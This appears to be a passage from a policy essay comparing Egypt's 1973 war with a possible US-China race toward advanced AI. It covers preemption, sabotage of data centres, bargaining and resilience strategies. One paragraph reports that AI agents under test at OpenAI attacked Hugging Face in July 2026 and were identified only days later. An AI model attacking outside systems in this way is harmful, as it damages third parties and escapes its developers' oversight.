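A country further behind has less to gain from waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this reasoning, the country to worry about has a large arsenal and little chance of catching up, a description that fits Russia better than China.

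A trailing power can also respond by hurrying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race in which the country that comes second gets nothing. In the standoff, the smallest prize that would justify a first strike is

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the cost of trying. If π is 0.5 and *I* is 10, raising *D* from 100 to 1,000 raises the prize needed to justify a strike from 120 to 1,020, so the prospect of a terrible war deters both sides. In the AGI race *D* drops out of the calculation, because a country that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely when its rival may cause one anyway.

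A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that each side would have an incentive to launch an unsafe system before the other could. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute. But if that assumption is even partly true, a trailing power may be more likely to cut corners on safety than to attack.

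The American chip controls on China come closest to what Egypt experienced, because the leading power imposes them and the trailing power can see the harm they do. The American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 is the worrying precedent, but Japan was running out of fuel, while China can keep developing AI with the chips it has.

### What the leader's strengths do not cover

Egypt planned its attack to offset Israel's advantage in aircraft and tanks. A trailing AI power could similarly try to offset its rival's lead by attacking the buildings, suppliers and people that produce the rival's AI, since better AI does not automatically protect them. Iran was far weaker than the United States, but during their conflict in March 2026 it bombed Amazon data centres in nearby Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

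Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that a military AGI would probably have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, at least when first deployed. Today's AI performs impressively in many fields but still makes basic mistakes.

Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets is a stronger argument against trying to destroy a whole national AI programme than against a limited attack. Egypt could not destroy the Israeli army, and Sadat did not ask his generals to try. Similarly, a trailing power that only wanted to delay one project, or to show that it was serious, would not need to hit every data centre.

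But Egypt's success lasted longer than the effects of sabotage would. Its soldiers stayed on the east bank of the canal, and Israel had to bargain over their presence. After an act of sabotage, the leading power would repair the damage and improve its defences, so the same method would probably not work twice. The attacker would have gained a delay, which it would have to use to catch up or reach an agreement.

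### A small aim to bargain over

Delaney begins *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* with the standard puzzle of why states fight when a deal could leave both better off. In his example, Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. If we also assume that the prize is worth 100 and that war does 10 worth of damage to each side, Strongland can expect 70 from a war and Weakville 10, so any deal that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both. Delaney explains that such deals can fail when one side has private information or cannot commit to keeping the bargain.

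The commitment problem is much worse with AI than it was in the Sinai. Suppose Strongland's chance of winning will rise to 99 per cent next year. Weakville would then expect to lose more from a war than it could gain, and Strongland could demand everything. Unless Strongland can commit now not to do so, Weakville may prefer to fight while fighting is still worth 10. Israel's military advantage did not jump like that after it signed an agreement, and Egypt and Israel could carry out their bargain in stages.

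A trailing AI power could pursue smaller aims, such as access to chips, advance notice of the most ambitious projects, or inspections. Chip controls look the most like the Sinai, because Washington could relax them in stages and tighten them again if China broke the deal. But Israel gave back a desert that Egypt agreed to keep mostly free of troops, whereas more chips would directly help China catch up.

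On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the next exchange is due by November. A channel is useful, but Sadat had one too, and he attacked after months of secret talks had brought him nothing. The dialogue will therefore reassure China only if Chinese leaders think it can change something they care about.

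Sadat's plan worked largely because Israel depended on the United States for weapons and diplomatic support. The United States has no such patron for China to appeal to. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that even a state's allies would be gravely concerned if it began a recursion, since they too would suffer if it lost control. America's allies might therefore press it to slow down, but they have much less power over Washington than Washington had over Israel. A foreign attack on American data centres would also be more likely to unite those allies behind the United States than to turn them against it.

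### Would the conflict stay limited?

Sadat lost control of his limited war after 14 October, and it took outside pressure to stop the Israeli army. No outside power could easily impose a ceasefire in a war between the United States and China. Nuclear weapons would give both governments a strong reason to keep a conflict small, but they would also make escalation far worse than anything Egypt risked.

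Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

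In 1973 everyone knew that Egypt had crossed the canal, and Sadat could see roughly where his army stood. With sabotage, it is much harder to tell who did it and how far it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since a state will hesitate to start a project if it expects someone to wreck it. That may be true of deterrence, but an attacker that wants negotiations has to state its demands, and so has to admit what it did. If it stays silent, the victim may blame the wrong country or treat the damage as an accident.

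An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to identify who is behind an attack. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In a crisis, a government might blame a foreign rival during a similar delay.

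Neither side could easily measure the damage from an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The attacker might think it had caused a short delay while the victim feared the loss of its whole lead. The victim might then retaliate much harder than the attacker expected.

For now, China has less reason to attack than Egypt had. Its leaders do not seem to find their position unbearable, and they lose less by waiting than Egypt did. An attack would also risk nuclear war, and they would have no outside power to rescue them. A covert attempt to slow an American project is easier to imagine than an open attack like Egypt's. The danger would increase if the United States made a sudden and obvious leap that China could not copy.

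### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and, above all, make its society and its AI industry harder to cripple. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, so no single step would give one country control over the rest. If he is wrong, the promises of restraint would be much harder to keep.

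Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue against heavy defences for AI projects because they think a rival could see them as a drastic escalation. The October War gives some support both to this view and to the case for defences. Israel's strength held Egypt back for three years, but its defences did nothing to reduce Sadat's reasons for fighting. Defences also take time to build, and a trailing power that saw its last chance for sabotage disappearing might take it.

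A promise not to attack would not have satisfied Sadat, because he objected to what Israel was already doing with its superiority. A trailing AI power would likewise worry mainly about how the leader would use its advantage. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI-based capabilities, so that other countries do not think it means to subjugate them. A trailing power would most want a promise of such restraint, but the further ahead the United States gets, the harder it will be for other countries to hold it to that promise.
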